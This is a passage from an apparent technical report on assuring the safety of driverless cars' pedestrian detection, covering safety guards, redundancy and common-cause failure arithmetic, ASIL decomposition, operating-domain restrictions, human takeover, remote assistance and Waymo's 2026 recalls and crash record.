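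Guards can also check the network's inputs or its internal state. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, distinguish three types. An environment guard detects conditions in which the network is known to perform badly, such as darkness, which a light sensor can detect. A health guard checks for signs that the network's output is unreliable, for instance by altering the image slightly and testing whether the output changes. A behaviour guard checks the outputs against fixed limits, as RSS does.

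The health guard can miss errors that the network makes consistently. If the training data included no wheelchair users, for example, the network may miss one in every altered copy of the image. Environment guards can also use confidence scores that the network learns to produce along with its answers, but these scores are not probabilities, and developers have to recalibrate them whenever the model changes. The templates recommend keeping machine learning out of the guards because it could make them impossible to verify.

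Independent knowledge of the street would solve the problem. It exists for some objects, such as traffic lights, but no map shows where pedestrians are. In one example from the templates, satellite positioning removes 80 per cent of false traffic light detections, presumably by comparing each detection with the known positions of lights.

### Emergency braking without learned perception

A guard can also build its own crude model of the road. Radar measures the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead, and a conventional program can use these to calculate when the car has to brake. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider strong assurance feasible for such a system within narrow conditions, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

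Its first weakness is that it covers only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which the emergency braking systems then on sale helped somewhat against rear-end collisions, but not at all against side collisions at junctions. Crashes by human drivers may also be a poor guide to how a driverless car will fail.

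The second problem is false alarms. A guard that checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm in only one check in a million would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours. Each hard stop could cause a rear-end collision. Designers can make the guard wait for stronger evidence, but it will then brake later and detect fewer people.

The guard also restricts the main system. The planner might correctly classify a manoeuvre as safe and still have to avoid it because the guard would brake hard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a safety layer between the main system and the guard. For example, the main system might recognise a cardboard box on the road and plan to drive over it, while the guard would detect an unknown obstruction at the last moment and stop. A middle layer could detect the obstruction earlier and change lanes as a precaution.

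Nuclear power stations use similar layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it. Only the shutdown system has to meet the nuclear safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. In cars, the equivalent middle layer can use machine learning because its purpose is to reduce the number of emergency stops, not to guarantee safety.

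A defender of simple guards can argue that they don't need to model every kind of accident, because whatever the danger, the car has few possible responses in the last second, mainly braking and swerving. Bloomfield and Rushby think a collection of such guards could be acceptable if engineers can show that it always selects the right response. For a pedestrian, the guards would have to detect the person without learned perception and reliably distinguish someone about to step into the road from someone waiting at the kerb.

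### Which architectures engineers can assure

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of combining these components. In the table, an action guard is a conventional program that checks planned manoeuvres, and a backup guard is a conventional emergency system with its own simple sensing.

| | Design | Assurable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned perception and action without a guard | No | Everything depends on the networks |
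| 2 | Design 1 with a backup guard | Yes | The backup does not need the networks |
| 3 | Design 1 with an action guard that uses the same local model | No | An error in the model misleads both |
| 4 | Design 1 with both guards | Yes | The backup provides assurance, and the action guard makes it intervene less often |
| 5 | Design 3, but with separate learned perception for the action guard | No | Nobody has assured either model, and nothing compares them |
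| 6 | Different perception systems that build one shared model, with an action guard | Weakly | The case depends on the perception systems failing differently |
| 7 | Design 6 with a backup guard | Yes | As in design 4, with better perception |
| 8 | Design 7 with several specialised backup guards and an assured detector that selects one | Yes | Each backup suits particular conditions, so there are fewer false alarms |

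Every design marked "yes" in the table has a conventional backup guard, but the assurance extends only to the hazards that this guard can detect and avert. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the coverage of the backup in design 2 needs careful justification for a driverless car, and the same is true of designs 4, 7 and 8.

Suppose testing supports a claim that the network dangerously misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and that a radar brake saves nine out of ten of those people. The combined failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per encounter, more than 3,000 times the target. To reach the target, the brake could fail in at most three of every 100,000 cases that the network misses, so it would have to detect pedestrians more reliably than the network does, and without machine learning.

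Designs 7 and 8 provide no more assurance than design 6 when the backup cannot detect the hazard. Assurance then depends on how much combining different perception systems adds.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose two perception channels each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car brakes if either detects one. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸.

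Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a dark coat at night. If p is the miss rate of each channel and β the shared fraction, the probability that both miss is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β = 0.05, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is 9 × 10⁻⁹. The pair's failure probability is therefore 500 times the value obtained by simple multiplication. As the table shows, a third channel helps little if the shared causes defeat it too.

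| Share of misses with a common cause | Both of two channels miss | All three channels miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 per cent | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 per cent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 per cent | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Even if two channels each missed just one person in 100,000, they would meet the pedestrian target only if no more than about three in every 10,000 of those misses were common to both.

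Channels can fail together without any common parts, simply because some scenes are hard. Suppose 1 per cent of scenes are difficult, each channel misses one person in 100 in those scenes, and neither ever misses anyone elsewhere. Each channel's overall miss rate is still 10⁻⁴. Suppose also that within a difficult scene the two channels fail completely independently. The probability that both miss is then 0.01 × 0.01², or 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times higher than 10⁻⁸. In general, if the channels miss a person in a given scene with probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, then

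P(both miss) = average(θ₁) × average(θ₂) + covariance(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive when scenes that are difficult for one channel tend to be difficult for the other. It is negative when each channel tends to do well where the other does badly, and the pair then fails together less often than independent channels would. This possibility is the best argument for combining different kinds of sensors instead of several cameras. For example, darkness affects a camera but not a radar, while a person may reflect radar weakly but show up clearly in a camera image.

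Redundancy also involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a person, it brakes for the false detections of both. Requiring the channels to agree makes false alarms rarer, but the car then fails to brake if either channel misses the person.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

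Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions, all written to one specification, on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on average on 0.07 per cent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, at most about 170 inputs would have caused more than one version to fail. The actual number was much greater, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99 per cent confidence. Other researchers later confirmed the result.

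Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than those with a single component, and the experiment does not show otherwise. But it is hard to show how much diversity improves a particular system's reliability.

Testing cannot show that redundant versions fail independently at the level safety requires. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Suppose the true rate of joint failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour. A 100-year test would probably still contain no joint failure, and the developer might conclude that the versions were independent when they failed together a thousand times more often than independent versions would. For the pedestrian detector, testers would need about a billion encounters without a joint miss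 to show that two channels miss the same person rarely enough, which is as many as they would need to show that a single channel met the same target.

Language models have made extra versions of a program cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people starting to experiment with many programs written from one specification, when N versions used to cost about N times as much as a single program. The versions may not be independent, however, because programs written by the same model may well contain the same misunderstandings.

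Neural networks can also fail together because developers often train them on the same public photographs, start from the same pretrained weights or reuse labels with the same mistakes. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that image-recognition networks of different designs made remarkably similar errors. They measured errors in ordinary classification, though, whereas a safety case needs an estimate of how often two channels miss the same pedestrian in traffic.

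Calculations that assume sensors fail independently can overstate the benefit of redundancy. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate in the Dstl templates that if five independent sensors are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is right 99.1 per cent of the time. But if one object in fifty is of a kind that no training set contained and every sensor misses it, the majority cannot be right more than 98 per cent of the time, however many sensors the developers add. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask for evidence about shared causes of failure, or at least a limit on how dependent the sensors are. In an earlier project, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues also recommend diversity, but they advise engineers not to assume independence and to base estimates of correlation on experiments where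 possible.

### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 lets car manufacturers take credit for redundancy through ASIL decomposition. Engineers divide one safety requirement between two redundant components, so that one or both can be developed to a lower level than the original requirement. An ASIL D requirement can be split into C and A, B and B, or D and ordinary quality management. If quality management counts as zero and A through D count as one through four, the two levels always add up to the original.

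Each component must be able to satisfy the safety requirement by itself. The engineers must also show that the two are sufficiently independent, meaning that a failure of one does not cause the other to fail and no single cause can make both fail. They examine what the components share, such as power supplies, processors, software libraries and sensors.

Two of these splits look attractive for a pedestrian detector. The split into D and ordinary quality management puts the whole safety requirement on an ASIL D guard, so the network needs no safety rating. The guard must then be able to brake for pedestrians without the network, which brings back the problem of the radar brake. The split into B and B shares the requirement between two perception channels. If both are camera networks trained on similar recordings, a single gap in the data can make both fail, so they would not pass the test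 of independence. A camera and a lidar are more likely to pass, at least if different teams train their networks on different data.

Even a valid ASIL decomposition would not establish a failure rate, because two ASIL B components have the same levels whether they share 1 per cent of their misses or 20 per cent. Aircraft designers in Europe could not use a similar argument for a network, since EASA does not let them lower assurance levels inside a machine-learning component.

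### Fusing the sensors

Redundant sensors also need a program that combines their reports, and that program can fail even when every sensor has detected a pedestrian. This happened in the Uber crash of 2018, when the car detected the pedestrian but kept changing her label. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car combined data from its cameras, radar and lidar using a scheme that gave priority first to one sensor and then to another. No label lasted longer than about 1.2 seconds. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers less than two metres in that time, so the tracking software never had a long enough record under one label to work out her path.

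In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the sensors detected her, and the failure came from the fusion and tracking software that all the channels shared. Three excellent sensors cannot make up for faults in shared software, so that software has to meet the whole target by itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a second channel, used for safety, that detects objects without classifying them and puts a cautious "safety box" around each. In the Uber crash, such a channel might have recognised that something was moving into the lane without having to decide whether it was a bicycle. But keeping two models of the street creates new disagreements and false alarms, and Bloomfield and Rushby find it hard to provide credible assurance that the simpler model is more trustworthy.

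Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a single model that predicts what the sensors should measure next. While the predictions are roughly right, the system makes small corrections. A large error counts as a "surprise" and triggers slower, more deliberate reasoning. For example, if a vehicle the car has been following suddenly vanishes, the system might infer that an undetected white lorry is blocking the view, add the lorry to the model and change lanes. This would avoid much of the flickering seen in the Uber car, because the system would weigh each new label against everything already in the model. But they expect only modest confidence in this arrangement and rely on a conventional backup for assurance.

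### Obstacle detection on freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) made the most detailed attempt to reach a high assurance level by adding channels. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* covers driverless freight trains on open lines at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the tolerable rate for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, reasoning that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

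The design uses three modules, each with two camera channels. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses either conventional image processing or a differently trained network. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. All three modules feed a final voter, and the train brakes unless they all report that the track is clear.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues give the fuller version of the calculation in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). They found no published detector that misses fewer than 2 per cent of obstacles, so they assume that each channel misses 4 per cent. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day.

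| Stage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | Assumed | 0.04 per event |
| One module | 0.04² | 0.0016 per event |
| One module, per hour | 0.0016 × 2/24 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules, per hour | 0.0016³ × 2/24 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The result is about 300 times better than the target, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. Peleska and colleagues conclude that the system could be certified today for low-speed freight trains. They consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible because existing obstacle detectors are reliable enough only up to about 120 km/h.

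Almost all of the improvement comes from assuming that six camera channels fail independently. The rate stays within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour only if no more than about one obstacle in 830,000 is missed by all six channels, or three in every 100,000 of the obstacles that a single channel misses. If 5 per cent of the misses were common to all six, the rate would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, roughly 1,700 times the limit and no better than that of a single module with independent channels.

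Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that independence can fail, because fog, snow and sandstorms can affect every camera. They expect at least one channel to recognise such conditions, since fog produces a series of images without shapes and snow looks like random noise. The train would then stop. This deals with severe weather but perhaps not with a light mist that hides only distant obstacles.

They propose a statistical test for the remaining failures. While both channels process the same images, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were decisive for each answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its design.

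A strict version of this test might reject two good detectors, because both should base their answers on the pixels that show the obstacle. The test could also pass two detectors that rely on different pixels but miss the same grey rock on grey ballast. The benefit of a second detector depends on whether it misses the same obstacles as the first. No feasible test can rule out shared misses as rare as one in 830,000, so Butler and Finelli's objection applies in full.

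The researchers also propose a way to estimate each channel's own error rate. They group images that the network treats alike into classes, then draw random obstacle images until they have covered every class many times. If no image falls outside the known classes, any undiscovered class is probably rare. But the estimate depends on the image collection, because a type of obstacle missing from it will not appear no matter how many images they draw.

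A railway could not use the calculation under the existing signalling standard, EN 50129. Gleirscher and colleagues note that the standard allows credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, not against errors left by imperfect training. They propose instead to use UL 4600, which allows a safety case to include such errors.

By the same arithmetic, six independent channels in a car that each miss 4 per cent of pedestrians would all miss the same person with a probability of 0.04⁶, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which almost meets the target of 3 × 10⁻⁹. But the car in the worked example has 240 critical encounters a day, compared with the train's two events, and shared causes of failure would invalidate the calculation for the car in the same way.

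A train can also tolerate false alarms better than a car can. Any of the six channels can make the train brake, so if each raised one false alarm every 100 hours, the train would stop about every 17 hours. Signalling keeps other trains out of the section behind it, so the stop causes a delay but is seldom dangerous. A car that braked hard that often in city traffic would endanger the people behind it.

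## Limiting operating conditions and relying on human fallback

Even with guards and extra sensors, a driverless city car falls well short of its target of 3 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous misses per encounter. But that target depends on where the car drives, how fast it goes and who can step in when it fails. A developer can therefore relax the target by restricting the operational design domain (ODD) or by keeping a person ready to take over.

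### Slower vehicles and emptier roads

Lower speed makes collisions less severe and shortens stopping distance. Choosing roads or hours with few pedestrians reduces exposure. A ban on driving in heavy rain barely changes the severity or exposure rating, but it keeps the network away from images it handles badly.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a driverless taxi run by Alphabet's Waymo might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. Waymo had no permanent remedy yet, so by 20 April 2026 it had tightened the weather restrictions on driving and updated the maps for all affected cars, according to NHTSA.

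Comparing a car at 50 km/h on city streets with a shuttle at 15 km/h on a fenced track shows how much a restriction can achieve. Suppose the car has ten encounters an hour in which a miss could be dangerous, while someone climbs onto the shuttle's track once in every 100 hours of operation. Rosén and Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*, fitted a curve to German crash records that gives a pedestrian about an 8 per cent chance of dying when hit at 50 km/h and 0.4 per cent at 15 km/h, though the lower figure is uncertain. If one dangerous miss in ten kills somebody at 50 km/h, about one in 200 would at 15 km/h.

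The fence reduces exposure from E4 to E2, because people are on the track for less than 1 per cent of the operating time. The low speed arguably reduces severity from S3 to S2. Controllability stays at C3. The table uses the same budget as before, 3 × 10⁻⁹ pedestrian deaths per hour due to perception.

| Vehicle | Dangerous encounters per hour | Misses that kill | Tolerable misses per encounter | Rating |
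|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, city streets | 10 | 1 in 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | ASIL D |
| 15 km/h, city streets | 10 | 1 in 200 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | ASIL C |
| 50 km/h, fenced track | 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | ASIL B |
| 15 km/h, fenced track | 0.01 | 1 in 200 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | ASIL A |

The fence relaxes the target by a factor of 1,000, and the lower speed relaxes it by a factor of 20. Together they bring it to about one miss in 17,000 encounters (6 × 10⁻⁵), which a careful developer could hope to support by testing. Slowing the car without separating it from pedestrians leaves a target more than a thousand times stricter than the 10⁻⁴ that testing can credibly support. If a regulator set the budget per mile, the shuttle's target would tighten to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, because the shuttle takes over three times as long to cover each mile.

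The fence also makes evidence scarcer. Testers need about 50,000 encounters without a miss to support a miss probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, which would take five million hours at one encounter every 100 hours. They would have to stage most of the encounters with dummies or volunteers, and staged encounters are not a random sample of real ones.

The shuttle may not need the network to detect people, because it should stop for any solid object on the track, and a conventional program can find solid objects with a laser scanner. If the shuttle takes half a second to react and brakes gently at 3 m/s², it stops within 5 metres. The car needs 23 metres, even though it brakes twice as hard. Factories already use laser scanners certified to SIL 2 to stop automated trucks when someone comes within a few metres. Manufacturers can specify the smallest and darkest object such a scanner must detect,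 but nobody can specify equivalent limits for a network that recognises pedestrians.

### Micro-ODDs

Few journeys can be confined to fenced routes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the ODD into smaller sets of conditions, called micro-ODDs, each with its own conventional guard. In dense traffic, the guard might be a forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it could use cameras and conventional image processing to monitor the road further ahead, and reduce speed instead of braking hard. Engineers would define each micro-ODD by what its guard can detect, so it need not correspond to a type of road.

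A separate detector selects the guard and needs its own assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is fairly simple and may not require AI. Suppose the car changes micro-ODD 20 times an hour, the detector selects the wrong guard once in 10,000 changes, and each mistake lasts ten seconds. The wrong guard would then be active for 1/180,000 of the driving time. If the network independently misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the two errors coincide in about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of encounters, which is within the target. But fog could cause both errors at once, and they would then coincide much more often.

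Even a perfect detector can select only from existing guards. No conventional guard yet detects pedestrians reliably enough on a crowded street, and dividing the street into micro-ODDs does not provide one.

### Recognising the edge of the domain

Each restriction adds a limit that the car has to recognise, and some limits are easy to check. Satellite positioning and a map show whether the car is in the permitted district, and a windscreen sensor measures rain. But the car needs its perception system to recognise a police officer waving traffic back or a lane closed with cones, so it relies on that system to detect situations the system may not handle well.

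Bloomfield and Rushby use freeways as an example of an easier domain than city streets, but roadworks put people and equipment in the lanes. Waymo began offering the public freeway trips in California in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall the driving systems of 3,871 vehicles.

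The new software was better at recognising roadworks, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside them. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered them. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Public rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

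The cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a second recall notice that records at least eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates an incident with three cars to 5 November, so the two accounts may give different dates for the same event. Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic while officers cleared debris.

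On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market but continued testing with specialists at the wheel. It said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On 19 November, the company filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). As of 28 November, Waymo had no final remedy for the freeway defect, and its driverless cars were still off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis,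 and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

Waymo's first filing gives two causes: the cars failed to recognise the roadworks, or they gave priority to avoiding something else. Better perception would fix only the first. The case also suggests that restrictions work better when a map is enough to enforce them, as with "no freeways". Enforcing "no closed lanes" depends on the car recognising a closure, which Waymo's cars did not always do.

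Some riders said they had switched to services like Uber during Waymo's first withdrawal from freeways, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. Trips that moved to ordinary streets passed more pedestrians, so a restriction that removes one hazard can increase exposure to another.

### Why stopping is not always safe

When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. It may pull over to the roadside, or stop in its lane if it cannot find a better place.

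A nuclear reactor has a clearer safe state than a vehicle, which can obstruct traffic when it stops. An emergency shutdown ends the chain reaction, and a shut-down reactor is almost always safer than one at full power, but its fuel still produces heat and needs cooling. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a complete shutdown can require expert operators, and refer to the Fukushima accident.

A car that stops on a freeway becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 110 km/h, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², needs 124 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 80 metres away, braking alone will not prevent a collision. Suppose a driverless car stops in a live lane once every 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 100,000 kills somebody. That adds 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, almost a third of the rate that the tenfold target allows for the whole car.

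Moving to the roadside can also be dangerous. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco stopped with the pedestrian underneath it, then dragged her when it started to pull over. A car must detect what is around it to pull over safely, but a perception failure may be the reason it has to pull over.

Stopped cars can also block emergency services. In July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders (Tsipursky, 2026, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*). California's new rules let emergency officials electronically order automated vehicles out of an area and require operators to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds (California Insider, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

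For the pedestrian detector, though, the main limitation is that the car moves to a minimal risk condition only after something has detected a problem. If the network misses a person and no other component detects the error, nothing triggers a stop.

### How quickly drivers take over

Experiments show how long people need to respond when a Level 3 car asks them to take over.

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested simulator drivers who were not watching the road when an obstacle appeared ahead. The car warned them either five or seven seconds before they would reach it. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse.

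*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control on a simulated motorway when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

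At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 metres in 2.7 seconds, well beyond its stopping distance of 23 metres. The European test case leaves 0.82 seconds before braking must begin, which is too short for a driver who is not already watching to help.

Drivers can take over at limits the car detects well in advance, such as the end of a permitted road. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping generally gives them at least ten seconds before the car begins a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. At 130 km/h the car travels about 360 metres in that time, so it often has to learn of the limit from a map rather than its sensors. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would still have missed the deadline, so the car also needs to be able to stop safely by itself.

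### Watching automation that rarely fails

Asking the driver to watch the road continuously removes the delay in handing over control, but people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped noticeably after the first half hour.

As driving automation improves, its errors become rarer and drivers find it harder to stay ready to correct them. If a detector misses one person in 10,000 and the car has ten critical encounters an hour, the driver has to correct a miss about once every 1,000 hours. Someone who drives for an hour a day would, on average, drive for nearly three years before having to correct one.

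*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten et al., 2018) tested this kind of supervision in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After the car had driven almost perfectly for 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object, even though some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Many apparently expected the car to deal with it, a mistake that a camera tracking the driver's gaze cannot detect.

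Habit may reduce attention further. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues studied 20 volunteers in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). Drivers using a system that controlled both steering and speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the trial as at the start. The sample was small, but the trial gave drivers time to develop habits, which a track test does not.

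In the track experiment, 72 per cent of drivers avoided a crash, well short of the 90 per cent needed for a C2 rating. If drivers did no better with pedestrians on city streets, the hazard would stay at C3, with no credit for driver intervention.

The effect on the failure rate is also small. A supervisor who corrects 72 per cent of misses reduces a rate of 10⁻⁴ per encounter to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is still about 9,000 times the target. Professional test drivers, who are trained and take regular breaks, may do better, but the safety driver in the Uber crash was looking at a phone. To meet the target, a supervisor would have to be as reliable as the radar brake, failing in at most three of every 100,000 cases.

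### What remote assistants can do

Many driverless fleets employ remote assistants. When a car's software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed, it can send an assistant camera images and a question, and the assistant may answer or suggest a path. At Waymo, the software stays in control of the driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes".

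A remote assistant can help when the car can wait, for example by interpreting a confusing set of cones or helping the car leave roadworks before it reaches the workers. But no assistant can react in time to a pedestrian who steps out in front of the car. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the assistant takes one second to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second to return. At 50 km/h, the car will travel 21 metres before it begins to brake, even if the assistant was already watching.

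Usually no person is monitoring a driverless car continuously. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants rely on the cars to request help, and failing to detect a pedestrian does not trigger a request. Companies have differed in how much they use remote assistants. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, said its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

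Human assistants also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin sent an assistant a query about whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

A single event can also overwhelm the whole service. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. But many requested human confirmation first, and the surge of requests left some waiting in the road. This is a common-cause failure, because the same power cut made many cars need help at once and left too few people available to provide it.

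Tsipursky proposes that regulators define which actions a remote assistant may authorise, how companies log them and how quickly they can withdraw that authority. Such rules would make assistance easier to assess, but companies still could not cite it in a safety case as protection in the last second before a crash.

### When restrictions leave a useful vehicle

Restrictions can make an assurance level achievable when people seldom enter the vehicle's path, a simple sensor can detect obstacles beyond the stopping distance, and stopping endangers nobody. The fenced shuttle meets these conditions. A car that parks itself in a garage closed to pedestrians might also meet them, as might a lorry in a fenced yard. Such vehicles can still save a lot of labour.

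The shuttle example shows that an operator may have to give up a lot when restricting operating conditions. A fenced shuttle does much the same job as the driverless trains that have carried passengers between airport terminals for decades without neural networks. Once the restrictions are strict enough for a laser scanner to keep the shuttle safe, the safety function no longer needs the network, though the network may still improve comfort or efficiency.

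Freight on freeways is a harder case. A driverless lorry that travels only between depots beside the freeway keeps most of its commercial value, and may meet a person on the road as rarely as the shuttle does. But Rosén and Sander's curve gives a pedestrian hit by a car at 100 km/h about a 90 per cent chance of dying. If nearly every dangerous miss kills somebody, the target is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, roughly a third of the lowest rate a large fleet could hope to demonstrate by testing. The lorry would also have to recognise roadworks and find somewhere safe to stop.

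A city taxi can give up much less. Even at 15 km/h, it would pass people constantly, and the target would still be 6 × 10⁻⁸. Keeping it away from pedestrians would relax the target much further, but it could then no longer reach most of its passengers' destinations. With an attentive driver at the wheel, it would be an ordinary taxi with driver assistance.

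## Judging the safety record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis already carry passengers on city streets, although nobody gave their pedestrian detectors an assurance level before release. Their record on the road is separate evidence of their safety. Waymo's record is now long enough to settle some questions about injuries, but not about deaths.

### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from its published figures. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are somewhat too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the human benchmark.

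| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The count of three serious crashes may rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it has the police report. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90 per cent.

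Crash rates are a better measure of safety than crash counts because the fleet is growing. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell.

The figures provide much less evidence about the pedestrian detector. At 30 mph and ten critical encounters an hour, 271.3 million miles contain about 90 million encounters. If perception failures caused all seven pedestrian injuries, that is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per encounter. Even if they caused none, the record would support an upper limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is eleven times the target for dangerous misses. The limit also covers only misses that hurt somebody, because crash databases don't record harmless ones.

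### How the comparison with human drivers works

The main peer-reviewed comparison is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a Waymo study covering the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's current figures use the same method:

1. The researchers take Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA has required of all operators of automated vehicles since 2021. Human crashes come from police records.
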